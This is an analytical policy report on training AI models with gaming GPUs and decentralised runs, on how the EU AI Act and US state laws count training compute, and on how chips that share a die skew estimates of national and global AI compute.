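Software can train a model too large for a card's memory by keeping most of the data in the computer's ordinary memory and moving it to the card when needed. *MegaTrain* (2026) reports training a model with 14 billion parameters this way on an RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020 with 24 GB of memory. The card performed about 30 trillion operations a second. At that speed, training the model on 20 tokens per parameter would take one card about 25 years. This method removes the hard limit on model size, but the developer still needs thousands of cards, and they have to exchange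 data.

If each card holds 1/145 of the model (two billion parameters) and the cluster updates the parameters after every 16 million tokens, the arithmetic for one update takes the 15,300 cards about 22 seconds. Each card then has to send about 8 GB to average its gradients with those of the cards that hold copies of the same parameters.

- **In a datacentre** where eight cards share a network link of 400 gigabits a second, this takes 1.3 seconds. That would add about 6% to the step, and the cards can do some of it while they are still computing.
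- **Over an internet connection** of 200 megabits a second, it takes more than five minutes. Without some way to send less data, the cards would spend over 90% of their time waiting.

The cards that share one copy of the model must also exchange intermediate results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends servers with NVLink for models above 70 billion parameters, because splitting single layers across several GPUs requires very fast links between them. A developer can avoid most of this traffic by giving each group of cards whole layers and passing the results from one group to the next. This works over slower links but leaves some cards idle at times.

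These estimates suggest that a purpose-built gaming cluster with a good network could reach a reasonable fraction of 40% utilisation, and possibly the full 40%. No published run has tested this at close to the necessary size. The largest training run over the internet with gaming cards had 24% utilisation. At that rate, 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would take about 25,000 RTX 5090s, and 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take about 250,000.

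### The largest runs so far

Decentralised training spreads one run over machines in different places, which communicate over ordinary internet connections. Several such runs have finished since late 2024. The table lists them alongside the Tsinghua run, which used gaming cards in a single cluster. The compute figures are estimates based on six operations per parameter per token, except the figure for Pluralis-8B, which its developers measured.

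| Run | Hardware | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Utilisation | 10<sup>25</sup> is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | up to 112 H100s, over the internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | not given | 170 times |
| Psyche Consilience (2025) | over the internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | not given | 35 times |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | about 135 B200s on average, over the internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | about 24% | 21 times |
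| Pluralis-8B (June 2026) | gaming, workstation and L40S cards, over the internet | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 24.2% | 325 times |
| Puro-2B (August 2026) | 24, then 96 RTX 5090s in one cluster | 2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> | about half the FP8 rate | 600 times |

Covenant-72B, the largest run, used datacentre hardware. Each participant had to provide at least eight B200s, which are NVIDIA datacentre GPUs. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) explains that when every participant holds a full copy of the model, each needs a server with several large GPUs. On average, about 17 participants contributed at a time, so the run resembled a group of small datacentres more than a crowd of volunteers.

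It worked because the participants communicated rarely and sent little. Each trained alone for 20 minutes and then shared a summary of its changes, compressed by a factor of more than 146. According to Lidin and colleagues, the exchange took about 70 seconds, so the GPUs spent 94.5% of their time computing. The batch sizes imply that each B200 did about 530 trillion operations a second while computing, about 24% of its rated 16-bit speed. The 94.5% figure isn't utilisation in the sense used in the card count above.

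Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, scored 65.6% in the same comparison but did better on some other tests. The method therefore produced a respectable model, about three years behind the leaders. The two earlier models trained over the internet, INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience, scored only 32.7% and 24.2% on MMLU, where random guessing would score about 25%.

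### How far was Pluralis-8B a gaming-card run?

Pluralis-8B is the strongest evidence that gaming cards can be used for AI training. The company Pluralis Research trained the model for 40 days in May and June 2026 and let anyone with a suitable card join. It split the model into seven consecutive stages, so no participant had to hold more than one stage. To fit the traffic through home-grade internet connections, the software compressed the results passing between stages about a hundredfold and averaged only 5% of the parameters at a time in the background.

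The run used 330 outside machines, with about 60 active at once. They joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping the training. Avraham and colleagues calculate that the run processed 63% as many tokens per unit of rated computing power as a comparable run on H100s in a datacentre.

Over the whole run, 55% of the contributors' machines had RTX 4090s or 5090s. The others had workstation cards or the L40S, which shares a die with the RTX 4090. By late June, the share of active machines with gaming cards had fallen to about 40%, and the L40S had become the most common model.

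Pluralis also supplied much of the computing power. It ran the first and last stages alone and kept four machines in each of the five middle stages, for a total of 44 machines. The rated speed of the last stage works out at 503.8 trillion operations a second per machine, which exactly matches the RTX PRO 6000 Workstation Edition. If all 44 machines had this card, Pluralis provided about 56% of the run's rated computing power. Utilisation was 36% to 39% in the stages it ran alone and 19% to 22% in the middle stages. Slow connections account for some of that difference, but Pluralis also deliberately gave the middle stages spare capacity.

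Many contributors were probably renting servers or using ones at work, rather than using home computers. Half of the contributors' machines had at least 504 GB of RAM, while a gaming PC usually has between 16 and 64 GB, and the median download speed was 703 megabits a second.

### Could home computers train a leading model?

A common view in AI governance is that training a leading model on a very large number of home computers will probably never be feasible, which supports exempting gamers from controls. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose an international system for monitoring AI chips and conclude that it could probably exempt consumer GPUs. They accept that some people would obtain small amounts of unmonitored computing power, but expect the system to govern the most powerful models anyway.

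The record so far fits this view quite well. Pluralis-8B would have needed about 144 times its average computing speed to reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 90 days. Demand to take part was also modest. The 3.3 million requests to join came from only 612 internet addresses, because contributors' software kept retrying. If each volunteer offered one RTX 5090 for eight hours a day, at 24% utilisation, the 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP run would need about 76,000 volunteers throughout. A company that could afford to pay that many people could rent a datacentre instead.

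Decentralised training is growing quickly. Covenant-72B used about eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 did some 15 months earlier. At that pace, a training run over the internet would reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in early 2028. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, and both used datacentre GPUs, but they show that training over the internet can work.

Larger models also make part of the problem easier, because communication takes up a smaller share of the cards' time. Doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the size of the results passed between stages but roughly quadruples the arithmetic in each stage.

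Much depends on whether heavy compression still works for a 290-billion-parameter model. Such a model would be more than 30 times the size of Pluralis-8B, the only run here that compressed the traffic between stages so strongly. Pluralis-8B's loss (the measure of prediction error that training reduces) stayed close to that of a datacentre run, but the comparison covered fewer than half of the training steps. Both runs used the same compression, so comparing them can show how unreliable volunteers affected the model but not how compression did.

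The argument that volunteers' home computers won't match leading developers' training runs depends more on people's behaviour than on engineering. It rests on the assumptions that few volunteers will join, home upload speeds will stay low, and leading developers will keep increasing their training compute. The last assumption seems safest. Leading models have already been trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by most estimates, so a volunteer run that reached this total in 2028 would still be well behind.

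These findings have little bearing on a single buyer with 15,000 gaming cards in a warehouse. That buyer has fast local links, machines that stay on and no volunteers to recruit, so the hardest problems of decentralised training don't arise. Aarne and Petrie list stockpiling exempt chips to build powerful clusters as a way to defeat their system. An exemption for gamers is therefore much easier to defend if it covers a few cards per household than if it covers any quantity, so a later section looks at bulk limits and declarations by shops.

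## How is the compute of a training run counted and reported?

Laws on AI developers are based on the number of operations used to train a model, whatever chip performs them, so an operation on an RTX 5090 counts the same as one on an H100. Someone who buys gaming cards in bulk may avoid most limits on chip specifications, but doing so doesn't avoid these laws. The number of operations is hard to determine, so developers have to estimate it. One of the two usual methods starts from the chip's peak rate, which can differ a lot between products with the same die.

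### The thresholds in law

| Law | Threshold | Applies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations | since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 | notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, keep it secure |
| California's SB 53 | more than 10<sup>26</sup> integer or floating-point operations | since January 2026 | publish a transparency report for each new model, report critical safety incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework |
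| New York's RAISE Act | the same as California's | from January 2027 | much the same as California's |

The EU presumes that a model above its threshold poses "systemic risk". A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing such a risk. The Commission uses a lower figure, 10<sup>23</sup>, as a sign that a model is general-purpose, a status that carries lighter duties.

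The EU's 2026 amendments to the Act appear to have left the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold unchanged. According to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, they took effect on 27 July and delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, but rolled back nothing already in force. The chapter on general-purpose models had applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline of the law, *AI Act* (2025). *Thomson* (2026), an August report on a family of models for legal work, still uses the threshold. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

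New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. The original included a $100 million cost threshold, but the final version adopts California's definition of a covered model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the compute total includes both the original run and later training. Developers must publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new or substantially modified model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

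Unlike total processing performance, these thresholds do not weight an operation by the bit length of its numbers, so a 4-bit multiplication counts as much as a 32-bit one. An RTX 5090 is eight times as fast at 4 bits as in the usual 16-bit training mode, so a developer that could train entirely at 4 bits might reach a threshold in as little as an eighth of the time on the same cards.

### The Commission's two methods

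The two state laws set a compute threshold but don't appear to prescribe how to calculate a training run's compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two methods for doing so. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, although they aren't binding.

The first method counts hardware:

*C = N × L × H × U*

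Training compute (*C*) is the number of chips (*N*) multiplied by the time in seconds (*L*), the peak rate of each chip (*H*) and the utilisation (*U*). If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results.

The second method works from the model and its data. For large dense language models, which use all their parameters for every token, the formula is the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token:

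*C ≈ 6 × P × D*

In the formula 6*PD*, *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The six is the sum of about two operations per parameter to process each token (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the model. *D* counts every token the model processes, including repeats. In one of the Commission's examples, the developer went through 61 billion tokens of data 164 times, so *D* was about 10 trillion.

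The second formula has no term for the chip, so it gives the same result for gaming, workstation and server cards.

Developers may estimate training compute by any method if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will. In the notice, they must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how they got it.

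For the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold, the general rule is to include all computing that contributed to the model's capabilities. This covers:

- the original training run and any fine-tuning;
- generating synthetic training data that isn't public, including samples the developer threw away;
- the training of any existing models whose parameters went into this one (separate rules apply to a company that modifies someone else's model).

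When counting a training run's compute, developers can leave out safety tests and other evaluations, failed experiments, the training of reward models, and operations that the chips repeat only to save memory.

Under the rule on synthetic data, the work of gaming cards that only generate a model's attempts in reinforcement learning probably counts, even though those cards never update the model. *Thomson* also counts the 32 GPUs that graded the attempts.

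### One run on two kinds of card

Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 120 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens, using 2,000 H100s and 4,000 RTX 5090s for 90 days. The cards multiply in 16 bits and sum in 32 bits, and both types average 40% of their dense peak rate in that mode.

| | H100 SXM | RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|
| Cards | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Time (million seconds) | 7.776 | 7.776 |
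| Peak rate (trillion operations a second) | 989.5 | 209.5 |
| Utilisation | 40% | 40% |
| Compute (FLOP) | 6.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

The total is 8.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The second method gives 6 × 120 billion × 12 trillion, or 8.6 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The two results differ by about 1%, and both are below the EU threshold. But the 30% margin means the true figure could be as high as 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is above the threshold, so the developer would have to monitor the total closely.

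For mixed hardware, the Commission suggests averaging the peak rates, weighted by the number of units of each type. Here the average is 469.5 trillion operations a second per card, which across 6,000 cards gives the same total as before.

The shortcut works this well only because both kinds of card have the same utilisation. If the H100s ran at 45% and the gaming cards at 25%, the correct total would be 8.6 × 10<sup>24</sup>. A developer who also averaged utilisation by number of cards would use 31.7% and get a total of 6.9 × 10<sup>24</sup>, which is 19% too low. The gaming cards make up two thirds of the fleet but do a fifth of the work, so they pull the average down too far. Utilisation differed by about this much between the stages of the Pluralis-8B run. It is safer to calculate the compute for each kind of card separately and add the results.

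### What happens with the wrong peak rate?

The table keeps the cards, the 90 days and the 40% utilisation, and changes only the peak rate.

| Rate the developer looks up | Total by hardware (FLOP) | Above 10<sup>25</sup>? | Compared with the second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct rates | 8.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | no | 1.01 times |
| RTX 5090 with 16-bit sums (419) | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | yes | 1.3 times |
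| RTX PRO 6000 Workstation, same die (503.8) | 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | yes | 1.4 times |
| sparse rates for both cards (1,979 and 419) | 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | yes | 2.0 times |
| advertised AI figure for the RTX 5090 (3,352) | 4.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | yes | 5.5 times |

Each of these mistakes puts the run above the EU threshold, but not above the state laws' threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. The developer would notify the Commission unnecessarily and might take on duties meant for larger models.

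The errors in the second and third rows are 23% and just under 30% of the reported totals, so they fall within the Commission's margin. They are this small only because the H100s perform most of the computation. In a fleet of only RTX 5090s, using the rate with 16-bit sums would double the total.

Underestimates are more worrying for a regulator. Suppose the 4,000 cards are really RTX PRO 6000 Workstation cards, and the same model trains on 17 trillion tokens. The correct total is 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> by either method. A developer who looked up the RTX 5090's rate would calculate 8.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> and wouldn't notify anyone. The true figure is about 40% higher, which is outside the margin.

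A report listing "2,000 H100s and 4,000 GB202 GPUs" for 90 days at 40% utilisation would fit both runs, although one is above the threshold and the other is below it. The runs can be told apart by the number of training tokens, because the lower compute figure is right for 12 trillion tokens but too low for 17 trillion.

### When is the second method a real check?

Multiplying *H* by *U* gives the average number of operations a card performs each second. If a developer measures that number and divides it by the wrong peak rate to get utilisation, the errors in the peak rate and utilisation cancel when the two are multiplied. The errors in the table arise when the developer gets utilisation another way, for example by taking it from an earlier run or assuming it. This is a particular risk before training, when the developer has nothing to measure but the Commission already expects an estimate.

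The usual way of measuring utilisation causes a different problem. Training software typically counts the tokens processed each second, multiplies by the operations the model should need for each token, and divides by the peak rate. Because this repeats the second method's calculation, a hardware estimate that uses the resulting utilisation figure will match the second method almost automatically, and the match is not evidence that either is right.

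An independent check of reported compute requires a measurement from the chip. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes one that NVIDIA uses on its own clusters. It multiplies the share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores are busy by the chip's clock speed as a share of its maximum. The software needs no information about the model.

Chips lower their clock speed under heavy load, so the share of time that a chip's tensor cores are busy overstates its utilisation. In one test of continuous matrix multiplication, an H100 averaged 1,352 MHz, while its tensor cores can reach 1,830 MHz. Even if the tensor cores had been busy in every cycle, the chip would have reached only 74% of its peak rate.

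This may explain a puzzling number in *Thomson*, which uses the Commission's hardware method for one stage of training its smaller model. With 128 NVIDIA B200s at 85% utilisation, it gets 8.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. *Thomson* also quotes the second formula but gives no result from it. The model started from one with 35 billion parameters, and this stage used 200 billion tokens. Even if every parameter were active for every token, the second formula would give only 4.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, about half as much. The model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the real gap must be larger. I think the 85% is closer to the share of time the chips were busy than to the share of peak performance they achieved.

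 It makes no difference to the outcome here, because both totals are far below 10<sup>25</sup>.

The two methods agree better for EngGPT2, an Italian language model. *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) reports about 235,000 GPU-hours on NVIDIA A100s at 21% utilisation, which comes to 5.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. The model uses about 3 billion parameters per token and trained on 2.5 trillion tokens, so the second method gives roughly 4.5 × 10<sup>22</sup>. Rounding and operations that the simple formula leaves out can produce a gap of this size, so a similar gap in the mixed-fleet example would not prove that the developer had used the wrong rate. A gap of a factor of two would be hard to explain any other way.

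The second method can also give wrong results. Using EngGPT2's total of 16 billion parameters would give 2.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, which is above the Commission's threshold for general-purpose models. Pedersen and colleagues found a similar mistake in a training job on 288 GPUs, where the software reported 54% utilisation but the chips' counters showed 26%. The software had overestimated the size of parts of the model, which inflated the count about threefold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, also discusses how difficult it is to estimate compute for complex designs and the need for standard methods.

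A wrong assumption about utilisation can distort a compute estimate as much as a wrong peak rate. Two of the Commission's worked examples assume 50% utilisation. One of them, an image generator trained for 200,000 hours on A100s, comes out at about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Pedersen and colleagues found an average of about 25% across 608 training jobs on H100s, and at that utilisation the estimate would be half as large.

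### What should a compute report contain?

Most of these errors would be easy to spot if developers recorded a few more details. For each group of identical cards, a sound report would give:

- the exact product and edition, such as "GeForce RTX 5090, 32 GB", and not just the die or the architecture;
- the number of cards and the hours they ran;
- the number format, the precision of the sums, and the dense peak rate for that combination;
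- the measured utilisation, how the developer measured it, and which peak rate it refers to.

A report on a training run's compute would give the model's total and active parameters, the tokens processed in each stage (including repeats), and any synthetic data. It would also show the results of both methods of counting compute and explain any large difference between them.

Many training runs mix number formats, and a chip's peak speed depends on the format. Suppose an RTX 5090 does half its operations at 16 bits, with a peak of 209.5 trillion a second, and half at 8 bits, with a peak of 419 trillion. The card spends twice as long on the 16-bit half, so the correct combined peak is 279 trillion, not the simple average of 314 trillion. Pedersen and colleagues use this time-weighted average for runs that mix formats.

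Developers could provide this information with little work, since they need most of it to manage the run anyway. The Commission already asks developers to document their method and assumptions, so it could request these details without changing the threshold.

### What can a regulator check without the developer's logs?

A model that takes 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train takes about that many on any card, so using a gaming card that shares a die with a datacentre product doesn't keep a run below a threshold on training compute. The threshold therefore avoids the main weakness of the datacentre test. But sharing a die makes the hardware estimate easier to get wrong and harder for an outsider to verify.

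A regulator could hardly tell 4,000 RTX 5090s from 4,000 RTX PRO 6000 Workstation cards by the power bill, despite the large difference in training speed. The 5090s draw up to 2.3 megawatts and the PRO 6000s up to 2.4. Purchase records are more useful because the invoice names the product. An inspector could also check how much memory the cards have.

A regulator that knows which products were used, how many, and how long the run lasted can calculate the maximum number of operations. The mixed fleet in the example could perform at most 2.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 90 days of 16-bit training. It would cross the EU threshold only at a utilisation above 46%, so the maximum alone doesn't show whether the run crossed it. If the regulator doesn't know the number format, the maximum is even less informative. At 4 bits, the 4,000 gaming cards alone could in theory perform 5.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>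 operations, twenty times what they did in the example.

The second method gives a much narrower estimate but requires the size of the model and the number of tokens. Anyone can count the parameters of a model whose files are public. For other models, the regulator depends on the developer's documentation. Outsiders have difficulty confirming the number of tokens for either kind of model. A developer that wanted to understate its compute would have to give consistent false figures for both the hardware and the data, which is possible but harder than misstating only one.

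*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that no current regime has an independent technical way to verify reported training compute, or to confirm that developers have disclosed all the relevant runs. Undisclosed runs are probably the more serious problem for gaming cards. A cloud company has records of which customer used which chips and for how long, but a developer that owns a warehouse of RTX 5090s may be the only one with such records. If it reports nothing, the regulator first has to find out that the developer has the cards.

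## How does chip sharing affect estimates of total AI compute?

No government publishes the total AI computing power in its country, so researchers estimate it from public evidence. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, has some of the most detailed estimates. It estimates that the main designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of chips by the end of 2025, with more than half of that total sold in 2025.

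Epoch AI leaves gaming cards, workstation cards and car chips out of its estimate of total AI compute. It also rounds sales of the L40, a datacentre card with the same die as the RTX 4090, down to zero. The estimate therefore includes hardly any products with a shared die from any tier. Leaving them out makes little difference to the world total, but it could matter a lot for countries that can't buy the best datacentre chips.

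*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the AI computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, total sales would reach roughly 45 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. About 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

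### What is an H100-equivalent?

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts chip counts into H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak rate of dense 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7, for example, has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Other number formats usually give similar ratios, and so does TPP.

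Gaming cards are an exception because they run at half speed with 32-bit sums. The table converts one million RTX 5090s by six measures.

| Measure | RTX 5090 | H100 | One million RTX 5090s, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | about 6,700 | about 15,830 | 420,000 |
| Dense FP8, highest rate (trillion operations a second) | 838 | 1,979 | 420,000 |
| Dense 16-bit with 32-bit sums (trillion operations a second) | 209.5 | 989.5 | 210,000 |
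| Memory capacity (GB) | 32 | 80 | 400,000 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 1,792 | 3,350 | 530,000 |
| Fastest link to other GPUs (GB/s) | 128 | 900 | 140,000 |

Of these figures, 210,000 is the most useful for training in the usual 16-bit mode, while the bandwidth figure of 530,000 is closer for running a small model for one user at a time. Epoch's definition specifies 8-bit numbers but not the precision of the sum. The RTX 5090's FP8 rate also halves with 32-bit sums, so two people following the definition could get answers that differ by a factor of two.

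The choice of measure can also affect estimates for datacentre chips. NVIDIA's B300 counts as about 2.3 H100s by dense 8-bit speed but about 3.5 by TPP, because its 4-bit mode is unusually fast. Del Sozzo and colleagues warn that estimates of GPU progress that mix formats from 16 bits down to 4 are nearly double their own. Li measures capacity for running AI agents with an index that also accounts for memory and the links between chips (*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). World capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year by that index but 2.6-fold by 8-bit speed.

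### Estimates from revenue and shipments

Epoch's estimate for NVIDIA starts with the company's reported revenue from datacentre computing. Epoch splits this revenue among chip models, mostly using NVIDIA's comments to investors, and then divides each model's share by an average price.

NVIDIA's chief executive said that by October 2025 the company had sold four million chips of the H100's generation and three million of the next, Blackwell, excluding China. Epoch's model gives estimates of 4.3 million and 2.54 million, respectively. The difference of 460,000 Blackwell chips equals around a million H100-equivalents, more than twice the TPP of a million RTX 5090s.

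NVIDIA divides its revenue into segments by how it markets each product, even when gaming and datacentre products share a die. An RTX 5090 counts as gaming revenue even if the buyer puts it in a server rack, so Epoch's total would not include the 96 cards that trained Puro-2B.

The L40 has the opposite problem because its revenue is part of the datacentre total. Epoch rounds the card's share to zero, so the model in effect converts that revenue into H100s. One analyst forecast L40 sales of $2 billion to $3 billion for 2023. At Epoch's average H100 price for that year, $2.5 billion would buy about 81,000 H100s. At an assumed price of $8,000 per card, it would buy about 310,000 L40s or L40Ss, equivalent to 57,000 H100s if they were all L40s, or 116,000 if they were all L40Ss. The estimate is about right, but only because the cards are both cheaper and slower than H100s.

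Shipment figures avoid the need to guess prices. Epoch estimated from datacentre evidence that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, but Amazon disclosed in February 2026 that it had 1.4 million. For Huawei, Epoch has to rely on other analysts, whose estimates for 2025 range from 200,000 to about 800,000 chips. NVIDIA doesn't appear to publish unit sales for its gaming cards.

### Estimates from components

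AI chips also need advanced wafers, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and CoWoS, a packaging process that joins logic dies to stacks of HBM. All three are in short supply, and Epoch AI estimates how much of each the four largest AI chip designers used in 2024 and 2025.

Cards built on AD102 and GB202 use ordinary graphics memory, so an estimate based on HBM or CoWoS misses all of them, including the datacentre versions.

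Counting wafers has a different problem, because dies from the same wafer can go into different product tiers. A standard wafer has room for about 70 GB202 dies. Suppose NVIDIA can sell 60 of them. As RTX PRO 6000 Workstation cards, they would equal about 31 H100s by TPP. As RTX 5090s, they would equal about 25 by TPP, or 13 in 16-bit training with 32-bit accumulation. If all the RTX 5090s were used only for gaming, they would add nothing to AI compute.

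In Epoch's data, gaming dies presumably fall under the "Other" row. That row also includes phone chips from companies such as Apple, unused factory capacity and errors in the model, so it can't show how many gaming dies there are.

### Customs records and datacentre surveys

Customs records help show where chips go. Epoch's national shares come from an explorer, launched in October 2026, that combines these records with data on domestic production. Comparing two countries' records of the same trade can also reveal missing goods. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

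Customs categories are too broad to separate cards by tier. World Trade Atlas' *AI compute supply chain* (2026) says that its codes cover all chips, computers and parts, not just GPUs. Price can help identify a card's tier, as in the California smuggling case, but a card priced at around $10,000 could be either a workstation card or a cheap datacentre card.

US import records sometimes include a chip's intended use. According to Consilium Law, importers claiming an exemption from the US tariff on advanced AI chips enter a separate code for each exempt use, such as a US datacentre. But the tariff covers only the most advanced AI chips, so these codes don't show how imported gaming cards will be used.

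Researchers can also survey datacentres directly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites in September 2026, which held an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. An earlier dataset in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covered 10% to 20% and put China's share at 15%. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch's figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and information about China's computing infrastructure is scarce.

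Researchers who know a site's power supply but not its chips have to assume which chips it uses. A hundred megawatts of GPU power can run about 143,000 H100s or 174,000 RTX 5090s. The 5090s, which are gaming cards, are equivalent to only 74,000 H100s by TPP, or 37,000 in the usual training mode. If the site used 5090s, researchers who assumed H100s would overestimate its computing capacity by a factor of two to four.

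Surveys can also miss clusters of gaming chips, because even a cluster that could perform 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 90 days would draw only about nine megawatts, far less than the largest AI datacentres.

### What if only some of the cards do AI work?

Suppose a country has one million RTX 5090s and people use 5% of them for AI. An estimate of the country's total AI compute depends on whether the researcher counts dies, products or uses.

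| What the researcher counts | H100-equivalents by TPP | H100-equivalents in 16-bit training with 32-bit sums |
|---|---|---|
| One million GB202 dies, assumed to be RTX PRO 6000 Workstation cards | 510,000 | 510,000 |
| One million RTX 5090s | 420,000 | 210,000 |
| The 50,000 cards used for AI | 21,000 | 11,000 |
| No gaming products | 0 | 0 |

By TPP, counting every RTX 5090 overstates the total by about 400,000, while counting none understates it by 21,000. Leaving out gaming cards is much more accurate in this case, and it remains more accurate as long as people use less than half of the cards for AI. Counting dies is worse still. It overstates real training capacity by a factor of almost 50, because the researcher assumes both the wrong product and the wrong use.

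Counting gaming cards as zero AI compute is still a poor estimate for a company if they make up most of its chips. The error is also hard to correct later, because a card's use can change after it is sold. A gamer might sell an old card to an AI company, or rent it out during the day and play games on it in the evening.

The total also doesn't show how concentrated the cards are. If every owner used their card for AI for 72 minutes a day, AI would take up the same 5% of the cards' time. But 50,000 cards in one well-connected cluster could perform about 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation, which is above the EU threshold. A million gaming PCs in separate homes could not easily do this, even with the same total hours of computing.

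### How much of the world's AI compute is missing?

Epoch points out that close to 90% of NVIDIA's revenue has come from datacentres in recent years, which makes its other segments much smaller by revenue. Gaming cards provide much more arithmetic per dollar, so their share of revenue understates their share of computing power. At its launch price, an RTX 5090 costs about $4,700 per H100-equivalent by TPP, while H100s have sold for about $25,000 on average.

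NVIDIA's revenue was $215.9 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, according to VoxBooster's *AI chips statistics 2026* (2026). The quarterly figures for datacentre products add up to about $194 billion, which leaves $22 billion for everything else. (VoxBooster's annual datacentre figure is slightly higher and would leave $19 billion.) If customers had spent all $22 billion on RTX 5090s at the launch price, they would have bought 11 million cards, or 4.7 million H100-equivalents by TPP. That is almost half the total for all dedicated AI chips sold in 2025.

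The figure is rough. NVIDIA receives less than the shop price, so the true number of cards could be higher than estimated. On the other hand, workstation cards provide far less arithmetic per dollar, and some of the revenue comes from car chips. Still, non-datacentre products probably account for much more than a tenth of the computing power NVIDIA sells, at least according to chip specifications.

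Most of that hardware runs games, and there doesn't seem to be a public measurement of how much is used for AI. The table takes the hardware's total as 4.7 million H100-equivalents and adds different possible AI shares of it to the 10 million H100-equivalents of dedicated chips sold in 2025.

| Share of non-datacentre cards used for AI | H100-equivalents by TPP | Share of AI compute sold in 2025 |
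|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47,000 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 235,000 | 2.3% |
| 20% | 940,000 | 8.6% |

Datacentre cards with shared dies would add perhaps another percentage point, if they still sell in quantities like those forecast for the L40 in 2023. Products with a shared die therefore probably make up between 1% and 5% of the world's AI compute, and a smaller share of its training compute. This is smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates, since most of Epoch's ranges for individual chips span a factor of about two. Even counting all one million RTX 5090s would add only about 2% to the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. Shipments of Google's TPUs reached two million H100-equivalents in one quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

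### Why does it matter more in China?

*Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It estimates that this was about a third of the country's total, which implies a total of roughly two million. The cases Epoch lists name only datacentre chips, so smuggled gaming cards would add to these figures.

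If China's total computing power is two million, counting all one million RTX 5090s would increase it by about a fifth, ten times the effect on the world total. If people used only 5% of them for AI, they would add 1%.

The three million or more RTX PRO 5500 workstation cards that Chinese companies have ordered could have a much larger effect. Since the card complies with the export rules, its TPP should be below 4,800, or about 0.3 H100-equivalents. Three million cards would equal about 900,000 H100-equivalents, close to half of China's total at the end of 2025. Epoch estimates that all the AI chips Huawei made in 2025 came to 530,000 H100-equivalents. By memory capacity, three million RTX PRO 5500s would equal more than three million H100s.

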